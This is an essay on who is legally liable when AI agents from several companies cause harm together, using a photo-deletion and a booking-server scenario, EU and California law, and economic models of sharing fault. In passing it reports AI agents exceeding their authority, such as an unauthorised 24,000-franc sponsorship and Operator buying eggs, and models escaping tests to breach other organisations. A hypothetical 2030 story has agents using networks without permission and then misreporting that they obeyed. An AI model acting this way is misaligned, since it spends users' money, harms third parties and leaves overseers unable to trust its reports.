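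Suppose a family asks X's household assistant to free up storage space. The assistant gives the job to Y's agent and tells it never to delete the last copy of anything. Y's agent starts on the home computer and calls Z's agent to clean up the online storage under the same rule. At the same moment, Y's agent confirms that every photograph has a copy online, and Z's agent confirms that every photograph has a copy at home. Both then delete their copies. A specialist charges the family $9,000 to recover the photographs. Each agent followed its rule, and each deletion would have been harmless without the other.

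As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a case in which AI agents from several companies caused harm together. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) analyses four incidents, each involving only one AI system. The law is unsettled even when it is clear whose system did the damage. Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped from tests and breached other organisations, and that nobody could yet say who was liable. Lawyers therefore have to predict how courts would apply doctrines that judges developed for people and ordinary products.

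### Was anyone careless?

In a negligence claim, the family would easily pass the but-for test. The photographs would have survived if X's agent had not passed the job on, or if either of the other agents had not deleted anything.

Carelessness is harder to prove, because each company's agent worked under a sensible rule. The family probably has its best case against Y, whose agent started both clean-ups and could have finished one before starting the other. Engineers know that a check can go out of date before a program acts on it, as happened in the Amazon outage. A court might decide that a careful developer would have guarded against this, even though Y's agent broke no rule.

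*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that a failure that spreads through well-behaved agents has no proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to impose liability. That seems too sweeping. Some scholars think a court could ask whether the general type of failure, rather than the exact sequence of events, was foreseeable. Yao agrees that this could help establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties.

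Herbosch argues in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that tort law needs only limited changes. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases, such as when it is unclear whether better treatment would have helped the patient. But that experience is less useful when the dispute is about fault rather than cause. Everyone may agree on how the family's photographs disappeared and still disagree about whether any company did wrong.

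A company might also be careless in choosing which agents its own agent works with. *Agentic AI Part II*, a post by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that courts may examine how carefully a company selected its AI vendor and whether the vendor warned of known risks. X would be in a weaker position if it let its agent hire any agent it could find.

Negligence law is least helpful when harm shows up only in statistics. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that there may then be no individual case that supports a claim. An applicant in Santander's lending simulation would have this problem, because the agent treated her like anyone else with the same score.

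### Was a product defective?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also doubt that product liability fits cases where every component works as its maker specified. That is an obstacle, but a product that works as intended can still have a defective design. The family could argue that a file-cleaning agent is defectively designed if it doesn't reserve the remaining copy before deleting another.

Under American law, a company that supplies a sound component is generally not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product, unless the supplier played a substantial role in integrating it. The company that assembled the product is the more natural defendant. Srinivasan objects that this doctrine assumes someone chose the parts in advance. X's developer never chose Y's agent or Z's, so a court would have to decide whether X had "assembled" anything.

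X could argue that it sold a household assistant, not a storage system made of three agents. The family could reply that X designed its assistant to assemble such systems, and that customers buy it for that reason. The family's argument seems stronger, but if a court rejected it, Y and Z could each argue that their own part was sound, and the family might have no one to sue under this doctrine.

### Does a company answer for its agents?

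An employer usually has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Srinivasan argues that this rule depends on finding someone who authorised the AI agent's actions, which becomes difficult when agents delegate to other companies' agents. The law on human agents partly solves this, because a person who appoints a subagent is generally responsible to the client for what the subagent does. But an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't literally be an employee or a subagent. A court might also treat the company whose agent took on the task as an independent contractor of the company whose agent delegated it, and companies generally don't have to pay for their contractors' mistakes.

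Yao uses these human relationships as models. In one of the four incidents, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the agent to seek access to the event, but not to commit him to a large payment. Yao proposes that courts read the log of the interaction to find where the agent exceeded its authority, and assign liability on that basis.

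In the photograph case, the log would show no such departure. The agents' task was to delete duplicates, and each did so under the family's implied condition that a copy should remain. Employer liability also requires that someone other than the employer committed a wrong. If a human assistant could have done what Y's agent did without being careless, that requirement isn't met.

### Did the companies do wrong together?

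The law can hold people jointly responsible if they share a plan to commit a wrong, or if one gives substantial help to another who is breaching a duty. The only plan X, Y and Z shared was to save storage space, which is not wrongful.

The family could instead claim that each company was separately careless and that together they caused a single loss. Srinivasan thinks such claims will often fail for lack of records, since most systems don't keep a usable account of what passed between agents at each handoff. Without one, the family might never learn that Z's agent was involved. But they may not need to measure each company's contribution. In the Scottish case about polluted drinking water for cattle, the court held three property owners liable for the full loss without knowing their separate shares. Those owners had polluted a stream, however, while the family in the photograph case might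 find no wrongdoer even with complete records.

### The excuse that California has banned

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies.

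According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the reason for the ban is that tort law depends on human action and allows defences when harm comes from an independent cause. Without the ban, an AI system's own decisions might count as such a cause. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that also argues that autonomy alone should not leave a gap in responsibility.

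In the photograph case, the law would not let X argue in its defense that its agent acted on its own. The family would still have to prove its case, and X could still argue that it gave a sensible instruction, that nobody could have foreseen the result, and that Y was more at fault.

Srinivasan complains that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. On the most natural reading, each company loses it for its own agents. It is less clear whether X also "used" the agents of Y and Z when its assistant set them to work. If it did, X could not blame their autonomy either, though it could still argue that their developers were careless.

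### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and explicitly covers software. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. A correction published in May 2026 moved the start date from 10 December to 9 December.

Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law, and many were late. Baird (2026) reported in September that twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands closest to finishing. Seven, including France and Ireland, had not published a draft. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Victims normally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country has not put into law, although courts should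 interpret existing law to match the directive where they can.

Where the rules apply, they answer some of the objections to product liability. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products connected to it. So Z can't defend itself just by showing that its agent works well alone. It could still argue that nobody would expect another agent to be deleting the other copy at the same moment.

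The directive also makes a manufacturer liable for defective components that were connected to its product under the manufacturer's control. Control includes authorising or consenting to a connection that someone else makes. X let its assistant choose its own partners, and the courts will have to decide whether X consented to each choice by doing so.

The family would also have help with proof:

1. If its claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that its product was defective.
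2. If the family proves a defect, and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
3. If the family has the evidence but still faces excessive difficulty, for example because the technology is complex, it need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes whichever it cannot prove.
4. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

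A company that never recorded its agent's handoffs may have little to disclose. The family could then rely on the third rule, because the missing records would help explain its difficulty in proving its case. Businesses are uneasy about these presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* notes that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them.

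If X and Y are both liable, their liability is joint and several, so the family can collect the full $9,000 from either. X owes the full amount even if others contributed to the loss, and it cannot use its terms of service to avoid paying. X can try to recover money from Y afterwards, but it may have given up that right by contract if Y is a small software company whose product X built into its own.

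A manufacturer can still escape liability under the directive if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might argue this about an unexpected interaction between agents. A deployer that only uses someone else's agent isn't a manufacturer. The directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data they don't use for professional purposes at all. It would cover the family's lost photographs, but not a company's $120,000 loss from the booking server's failure.

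### What Europe withdrew and what it postponed

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped with other claims. It would have let courts sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a business that loses money in an outage depends on national negligence law. The directive would not have solved the problem of harm where nobody broke a rule, because claimants would still have had to establish fault.

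The EU's AI Act instead sets rules that companies must follow before and after they sell AI systems. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Victims and regulators could learn what happened from these reports, but the requirement does not compensate anyone.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 because they assumed that each incident is a single event caused by one system. The paper called for the guidelines to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events. It also called for a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to make reports, because there may be no single company that can see the whole incident. One example is a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split its work into innocuous-looking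 tasks for Anthropic's Claude. The group was to blame, but a regulator who assessed each task separately could have missed the attack.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the reporting rules to take effect in August 2026. An amendment to the Act has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. Even after that, it isn't obvious that a photo clean-up agent or a booking agent would count as high-risk.

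Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that the AI Act does not mention risks from several agents. Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, covers cascading errors and unintended coordination, but it is voluntary.

### Which AI did it?

A court needs to know whose agent acted before it can decide whether a company is liable. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how difficult this could become with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults agents built on another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to inspect nearby equipment. A home assistant and an outside mapping service also take part.

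Three months later, the FBI arrives. The home network has been using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. The small agents no longer exist. The surviving systems all report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection. It is also unclear how many agents were involved, since Claude and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen.

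Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human or company that can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identification divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the units themselves. They think thick identification is necessary because even careful owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. Similarly, it would be strange if the law could punish only the shop when a shop worker attacked someone.

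One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate, and the AI in charge could give helpers narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. Investigators could trace any certified action back to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp could not escape liability by saying that a helper had exceeded its role.

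Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so the systems running an A-corp would have reason to avoid paying damages and to share control only with systems that have similar goals. A-corps whose systems chose badly would run out of resources. This prediction is the most speculative part of the proposal, because it depends on AI systems responding sensibly to financial losses.

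The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mainly for crime. Another worry is that A-corp owners would normally lose only what they had invested, so a victim could be left with a defendant that can't pay. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when they have put too little money into a company. They also argue that penalising owners for harm they could not have prevented has no deterrent effect.

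Identifying the companies is necessary, but it does not settle who should pay. Certificates would quickly lead the family to X, Y and Z, but each could still say that its agent had behaved properly. Tomašev and colleagues, like List, compare a group of agents to a firm, which can be liable as a single entity. But X, Y and Z share no funds, so somebody would first have to decide who pays into the group.

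### Who should pay along the chain?

Each of the main proposals gives different results for the lost photographs and the booking server.

| Proposal | Lost photographs | Booking server |
|---|---|---|
| The company behind the coordinating agent pays | X | Nobody, because no agent coordinates the others |
| Whoever could best prevent the harm pays | Probably Y | Probably the server's operator, even if it is the victim |
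| Owners pay according to the class of agent | X, Y and Z, in shares yet to be decided | The four deployers, in shares yet to be decided |
| Companies must log every handoff | Not decided | Not decided |

Making the coordinator's company pay is simple for victims because they usually know whose assistant they asked for help. Srinivasan suggests presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise, but also lists joint and several liability and division by fault as options. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) gives a reason for focusing on the coordinator. It argues that an agent that receives an answer from a model or a tool can refuse to act on it, so responsibility lies with that agent and ultimately with its owner.

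The power to refuse is of little use without information, though. X's agent may have known only that Y's agent had accepted the job, not that Y's agent would call Z's. Burgess also acknowledges that investigators of complicated systems will seldom find a single culprit and more often have to compromise.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, would instead look at who can prevent or repair the harm. A court would consider what each company knew, whether it could change the agent, and what technical and financial resources it had. If liability depended mainly on culpability, companies could cite their agents' autonomy as a defence, and an operator might benefit from not controlling its agent. In the photograph case, Kolt's test would probably make Y liable, because only Y's agent had information about both clean-ups.

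Often nobody will be so well placed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that model developers can't see how others use their models, deployers can't see agents outside their own systems, and regulators can't see either in enough detail. Kolt's factors may also conflict if the company with the most money knew the least.

The debate continued in the autumn of 2026. In Harvard Magazine, Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, described a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, who borrow from medieval English animal law. They classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them:

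- Pomeranians are low-risk systems with clear owners, such as a city's advice chatbot. The owners fix mistakes and compensate anyone harmed.
- Pit bulls are high-risk systems with clear owners, such as software that helps to prioritise emergency patients. They need closer regulation, and their owners can be liable for harm.
- Foxes are low-risk systems without a clear owner, such as an open model that thousands of developers have modified. Society mostly tolerates them, but a creator could be liable for malice or extreme carelessness.
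- Wolves are high-risk systems that nobody controls or answers for. Existing law may offer no one to hold accountable.

For systems with owners, this resembles strict liability, which would help the family because they have found no clear carelessness. But the scheme assesses systems one at a time. It would class all three storage agents and all four booking agents as Pomeranians, although each group did damage that its members would not have done alone. A regulator could classify whole combinations instead, but X's assistant may create a new combination for every request.

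Rossini (2026) argued in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, 2 December) that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. A chain of agents can easily hide these developers. X, Y and Z might all have built their agents on one developer's model, and a rule that focuses liability on the coordinator would leave that developer out unless X could recover money from it.

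Any of these rules could be combined with compulsory logs. Srinivasan wants a record of every handoff showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it, with a verifiable identity for each agent. Technical standards for much of this already exist, but no law requires companies to use them. Yao also thinks a reasonable developer should provide good logging.

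Companies may resist keeping records because, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out, a company bears the full cost of its own records while others receive most of the benefit. A single company that keeps no records can also prevent everyone else from tracing what happened, so persuading only the biggest companies to take part would not be enough. A central body that ran the identity register could gain the power to decide which agents may enter the market.

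Handoff logs also help only where agents deal with one another directly. In the case of the lost photographs, they would show that both checks came before either deletion, which would strengthen the family's case against Y. The booking agents never pass tasks to one another, so their handoff logs would be empty.

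## What does each way of assigning blame lead developers to do?

A rule about who pays for past harm also affects what companies do next. In the booking server example, suppose the deployers of A and B each earn $60,000 from running their agents, and the deployers of C and D each earn $40,000, whether or not the server fails. Each agent either runs at its usual rate or stays off. If all four run, the deployers earn $200,000 but the agents cause a $120,000 loss, so the net gain is $80,000. The best outcome is for either A or B to stay off. The other three agents then send exactly 100 requests a second, the server survives, and the net gain is $140,000.

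The table shows what each deployer pays, and what it has left, when all four agents run.

| Rule | A and B each pay | A and B each keep | C and D each pay | C and D each keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Shares of traffic | $34,300 | $25,700 | $25,700 | $14,300 |
| Full-harm charge | $120,000 | −$60,000 | Nothing | $40,000 |

Under the first two rules, every deployer earns more than it pays, so all four run their agents and the server goes down. Under Shapley shares, A's deployer would lose $10,000 by switching its agent off, and the other three would gain a total of $70,000.

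B's deployer could therefore pay A's deployer $20,000 to stop, and both would be better off. Exact shares can lead to the best outcome if the deployers can make deals like this. But they would have to find one another and agree in time, and the deal might break competition law if they are competitors.

### Paying for the whole harm

Under the full-harm charge, every agent that passes the but-for test pays for the whole loss. If all four agents ran, the charge would collect $240,000 for a $120,000 loss. But A's and B's deployers would each lose money, so either would rather stop. Three outcomes are stable, meaning that no deployer could gain by changing its own choice:

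- A stops and the others run, for a total gain of $140,000.
- B stops and the others run, also for $140,000.
- C and D both stop while A and B run, for $120,000.

The charge works because each deployer pays exactly the harm its agent adds:

deployer's gain from running = value of running − (harm with the agent − harm without it)

This is also the change in everyone's total gain, so no deployer can profit from a change that makes the group worse off. But the best outcome may require several changes at once. Suppose the agents can see the traffic before they start. If they start in the order C, D, A, B, then B stays off, which is the best outcome. If the order is A, B, C, D, then C and D stay off, and reaching the best outcome would mean starting both of them and stopping A or B.

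If A's and B's deployers have to decide at the same time, each might as well toss a coin. Half the time, exactly one agent runs. Otherwise, either both run and the server fails, or neither runs and capacity goes unused. The average total gain is $110,000, which is better than under exact shares but well short of $140,000.

The operator doesn't need to know what running is worth to anyone, which is a practical advantage. The charge matches the marginal-contribution method of Triantafyllou and colleagues, which never blames an agent more for improving the team's result.

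The charge fails when there is more redundancy. If the server failed above 99 requests a second, no agent would pass the but-for test, so all four could run and cause the outage, and their deployers would pay nothing. An operator could instead charge the full loss to the deployer of every agent that counts as a cause under the Restatement's broader test. All four deployers would then want to stop their agents. But this charge can also deter harmless work. With the usual limit of 100, if A, B and D are already running, C can do $40,000 worth of work without adding to the harm, yet its deployer would owe $120,000.

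### Why exact shares fall short

The economist Bengt Holmström found a general reason why shares that add up exactly can fail. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups in which each member chooses how hard to work and only the group's total output is visible. If the members share out exactly what they produce, no way of dividing it will lead all of them to make the best effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof, which for a team of four goes roughly like this:

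1. At the best level of effort, a little more work costs a member about as much as it adds to output. A member who slacks enough to lower output by $1 therefore saves about $1 worth of effort.
2. To prevent this, the member's pay must fall by at least about $1.
3. Nobody can see who slacked, so all four members' pay must fall by that much.
4. Total pay must therefore fall by about $4. But the team shares out exactly what it produces, so total pay can fall by only $1.

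The same problem can arise between an AI developer and a deployer. Suppose their system is likely to cause $120,000 of harm, and each company could prevent $60,000 of it by spending $40,000. Both precautions are worthwhile, but if the companies split the loss equally, each saves only $30,000 by taking its precaution, so neither acts. A company would act only if it bore at least two-thirds of the loss, and no split can give both companies that much. If each instead had to pay for all the harm that remained, both would act.

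Ordinary negligence law can also solve this problem. A court that knew the $40,000 precautions were reasonable could charge the remaining loss to whichever company had not taken one. But the court needs a standard of care to judge the companies by, and there may not be one when nobody broke a rule.

Holmstrom's solution is to stop requiring the payments to add up to the team's output. In Border's example, each member gets a bonus if the team reaches the best level of output, and nothing otherwise. Each bonus exceeds the cost of that member's effort, but together the bonuses total less than the output, so someone outside the team keeps the difference. Holmstrom suggests that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from the team an advantage over partnerships that share everything among themselves. But a member who expects the others to slack has no reason to try.

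Another solution is possible for the booking server, because its operator can see who sent what. A rule that always charged A's deployer the whole loss would collect exactly $120,000 and lead that deployer to stop, but it would be unfair because B behaves identically. If the two deployers split the loss, neither would have a reason to stop, because each would pay $60,000, exactly what running is worth. Drawing lots beforehand to decide which of them would pay for any outage would be fairer, and the loser would still stop. Drawing lots after an outage would give neither a reason to stop, because each would again expect to pay $60,000.

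*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a harsher kind of unequal treatment, a "massacre" contract that punishes every member except one if output is low. It can work when members dislike risk, and it can produce the best level of effort in more situations than any other contract whose payments add up to the team's output.

### A charge on total pollution

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied Holmstrom's idea to pollution from farms, in work that became a journal article in 1988. A regulator can measure the pollution in a stream but often can't tell how much came from each farm, and the weather affects the result. Each farm therefore pays according to the total:

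payment = t × (total pollution − target) + k

Here t is a rate per unit and k is a fixed penalty that applies only when the total is above the target. Both can differ from farm to farm. When the total is below the target, the per-unit part becomes a subsidy. Each farm faces the cost of an extra unit of pollution as if it were the only polluter, so it cannot pass part of that cost to its neighbours.

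Segerson shows that either part can work without the other. Farmers can choose the cheapest way to reduce pollution, and they have a reason to avoid spreading fertiliser just before rain. The regulator doesn't have to inspect every field. But a careful farmer may have to pay because of bad weather or careless neighbours. Subsidies can also cost more than the cleaner water is worth, because every farm is paid for the whole improvement.

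Charging each deployer a fixed $61,000 penalty whenever the booking server failed would produce the same three stable outcomes as the full-harm charge. That penalty is slightly more than running is worth to A or B. If all four agents ran anyway, C's and D's deployers would each pay $61,000, even though neither could have prevented the outage alone.

Whoever sets the penalty has to know roughly what running the agents is worth. Segerson acknowledges that a regulator would need estimates of the cost of reducing pollution, the damage it does and each farm's effect on the total. An operator that does not know what the agents are for would struggle to make similar estimates.

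### Group charges in the laboratory

Spraggon (2007), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*, tested a charge of this kind on groups of six people. Each player chose a number that stood for pollution, and higher numbers earned more. Without a charge, a group whose members all maximised their own earnings would have reached a total of 600. The target was 150, and every player paid 0.3 for each unit the group's total was above it or received 0.3 for each unit below it. Whatever the others did, each player earned the most by choosing a number 75 below their maximum, or as close to that as possible.

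The average totals ranged from 151 to 197, so the charge removed most of the excess. The next table shows how much of the possible improvement each type of group achieved, accounting for the cost to players of reducing their numbers.

| What players knew | Identical players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| Group size and everyone's payoffs | 96% | 85% |
| Group size only | 87% | 82% |
| Neither | 89% | 80% |

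Each figure comes from only three groups, and the groups with full information were at a different university, so small differences may mean little. In the unequal groups, players with high maximums cut their pollution too much and the others cut theirs too little. The charge therefore controlled total pollution better than it divided the cuts among players. Players with no information about the rest of their group were bankrupt in 40 of 450 individual turns.

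Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, tested fines on managers of Costa Rican coffee mills and on students. Participants played in pairs, and each player could cut pollution by up to three units. If a pair cut less than four units, either both players shared a fine or one of them, chosen at random, paid it. The best outcome was for each player to cut two units and earn 74, but it was also stable for each to cut one unit and earn 47.

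The pairs made the choices that theory predicted in 33% to 68% of cases, depending on the round. After allowing for the order of the games, the researchers found no significant difference between shared and random fines. When players didn't make the predicted choice, managers tended to do too much and students too little. Results from students may therefore be a poor guide to how companies would behave.

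Subsidies may create a further problem. If all six identical players in Spraggon's experiment had reduced their numbers to zero, each would have earned 50 a round instead of about 14, at the regulator's expense. *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005) reports experiments in which pollution also harmed the polluters. A charge on total pollution worked very well and a group fine worked fairly well, but a charge combined with a subsidy left people worse off than no regulation.

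Communication can help a group avoid the bad stable outcomes. Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006) found in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* that fixed fines worked better when players could talk to one another. An operator that charged the booking agents' deployers might therefore want to give them a way to contact one another.

### What each rule rewards

Companies can also respond to a charge by changing how they organise their agents, records or money, or by investing in prevention. For $40,000, someone could add a queue that spreads out requests to the booking server, so that all four agents can run without an outage. The total gain would then be $160,000, more than if A or B stopped.

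The next table compares the rewards under four rules. Joint and several liability here uses the Restatement's test and divides the final bill in proportion to traffic if everyone can pay. The flat levy is a fee each company pays in advance into a victims' fund. The row on partners uses the case of the $9,000 lost photographs, in which X's agent passed the job to Y's.

| Choice | Shapley shares | Full-harm charge | Joint and several liability | Flat levy |
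|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's owner splits its agent in two | Saves $14,000 | Escapes the charge | No effect | No effect |
| X avoids the loss by choosing a safer partner | Saves $3,000 | Saves $9,000 | Saves up to $9,000 | Saves nothing |
| A's deployer pays for the $40,000 queue | Worthwhile | Worthwhile if A would otherwise stop | Worthwhile only if others share the cost | Not worthwhile |

The full-harm charge gives owners the strongest incentive to choose a safe partner, but it is the easiest to evade. If A's owner splits its agent in two, neither half passes the but-for test, so the owner pays nothing. If B's owner does the same, nobody pays. Counting each owner as one participant would prevent this.

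Poor records can help a company under any rule that requires proof of what its agent did. The European presumptions about missing evidence reduce this advantage. Joint and several liability also gives a company a reason to keep good records, because it may need them to recover money from the other companies. A flat levy gives companies no reason to hide records or to keep them.

A thinly funded subsidiary is harder to deal with. Suppose A's deployer runs its agent through a company that has only $20,000 and immediately passes its earnings to the deployer. The deployer can lose at most $20,000, so it keeps the agent running however large the charge is. B's deployer, which has more to lose, then has to stop. If B's deployer set up a similar company, all four agents would run, and the operator would recover only $40,000.

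Spraggon warns that companies might also ignore a group charge so that their competitors have to pay. This could cost very little on the booking server. Suppose A is off and the other three agents are sending exactly 100 requests a second. If a rival's nearly penniless subsidiary then sends one more, the server fails and the deployers of B, C and D owe $120,000 each. A rule this severe would need an exception for sabotage and a requirement that companies have enough money or insurance to pay.

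Full compensation can also weaken the victim's reason to prevent harm. The server's operator would spend $40,000 on the queue if it had to bear the $120,000 loss itself, but it has little reason to if others will pay for every outage. A court could preserve some of that incentive by reducing the damages when the operator has been careless.

### When some companies can't pay

Suppose a court finds X and Y both careless over the lost photographs and assigns a third of the blame for the family's $9,000 loss to X and two-thirds to Y. Y has only $1,000. Under joint and several liability, X pays the family $9,000 and recovers $1,000 from Y. Under proportionate liability, X pays $3,000, Y pays $1,000, and the family is left $5,000 short. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* points out that proportionate liability also makes the victim find and successfully sue everyone responsible.

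Joint and several liability therefore gives X a $5,000 incentive to check that Y can pay or to insist that it has insurance. But this helps only if X can choose its partners. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* explains that economists generally favour joint and several liability when one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can with subcontractors. Proportionate liability may be better when the parties act independently. That suggests joint and several liability for a company whose agent hires others, and proportionate liability for the four booking agents, which have no control over one another.

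Evidence from American states suggests that joint and several liability, which can make one party pay for harm that others helped cause, does not always lead to more care. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell after states limited the rule. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review of earlier research, describes a study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which found fewer preventable complications after reform of the rule.

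One possible explanation is that victims had previously collected most of their money from wealthy defendants, which let others avoid paying. When each party expects to pay its own share, more parties have a reason to be careful. But states that changed this rule often changed others at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate.

In *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths*, the consumer group Public Citizen raised another problem with an earlier study of liability reforms and accidental deaths. The study relied heavily on changes in the first year after a reform, although cases typically take about two years to reach a verdict. An immediate fall in deaths might have another cause, although companies can react to a new law before any trial ends. The study also left out deaths in motor accidents.

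### Being safer than competitors

Market-share liability, the rule California's Supreme Court used for the makers of DES, gives a developer little financial reason to make its product safer. Suppose a developer has 10% of the market for booking agents, and a $200,000 improvement would prevent $1 million of harm by its own agents. The industry would pay $1 million less in damages, but the developer would save only $100,000 of that, and its competitors would save the rest. The developer would therefore lose $100,000 on an improvement that was well worth making.

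Unlike New York's version, California's at least rewards companies whose products are easy to identify, since they can prove that another company's product did the damage. A court could instead base each company's share on the risk its agents create. This would reward safer design, but the court would have to measure the risk, which is much harder than counting sales.

### Paying victims without finding a cause

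Insurance and compensation funds can pay victims without settling every argument about causation. Suppose each of the four deployers pays $30,000 in advance into a fund that covers one outage. The operator gets its $120,000 promptly. But each deployer pays the same whether or not its agent runs, so all four agents run and the outage happens. A fund that charged more when the server was busy would give deployers a reason to stop or wait.

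An insurer can also charge safer customers less or require precautions. If each deployer has a different insurer, each insurer may hope that another will pay for the queue. A single insurer that covered all four deployers would bear the whole $120,000 loss however a court divided it, so it would have good reason to spend $40,000 on the queue. That would benefit the group more than persuading A's deployer to stop.

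*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three ways to deal with harm from AI agents. The stick is liability, the carrot is immunity from liability for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more about their systems, and the net is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly. Immunity might encourage companies to be open, much as blameless reviews encourage staff to explain their mistakes, but it removes the threat of paying damages. No-fault schemes also remove that threat, unless the size of a company's contribution depends on its conduct.

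Regulators could combine two of these approaches by separating what the victim receives from what companies pay. A fund could give the operator of the booking server $120,000 for an outage and then collect a full-harm charge from A and B. The fund would keep any surplus, so the operator could not profit from an outage, and the charge would still give the deployers a reason to prevent one. Someone would have to investigate the cause, but the operator could be paid before the investigation ended.

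### How would AI developers respond?

The laboratory studies tested students and coffee-mill managers, and the studies of liability reform measured deaths and medical complications, so none of them shows how AI developers respond to different liability rules. A large developer may care more about its reputation than about a $120,000 bill, while a small one may close down before it has to pay. AI agents might also calculate their charges more accurately than the human players did, or find ways to avoid them that those players missed.

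American developers have also had few damages awards to respond to. Haykel notes that courts have generally treated software as a service, so the usual rules on defective products have not applied to it. Makers of self-driving and driver-assistance systems avoided liability in most cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system.

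Even a large charge can't make a developer fix something it doesn't know how to fix. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards designed to prevent this. Haykel argues that such failures can happen without gross carelessness. If no affordable precaution would work, liability can still lead a developer to limit what its agents do or delay their release. Whether that is a benefit depends on how much useful work the agents would otherwise have done.
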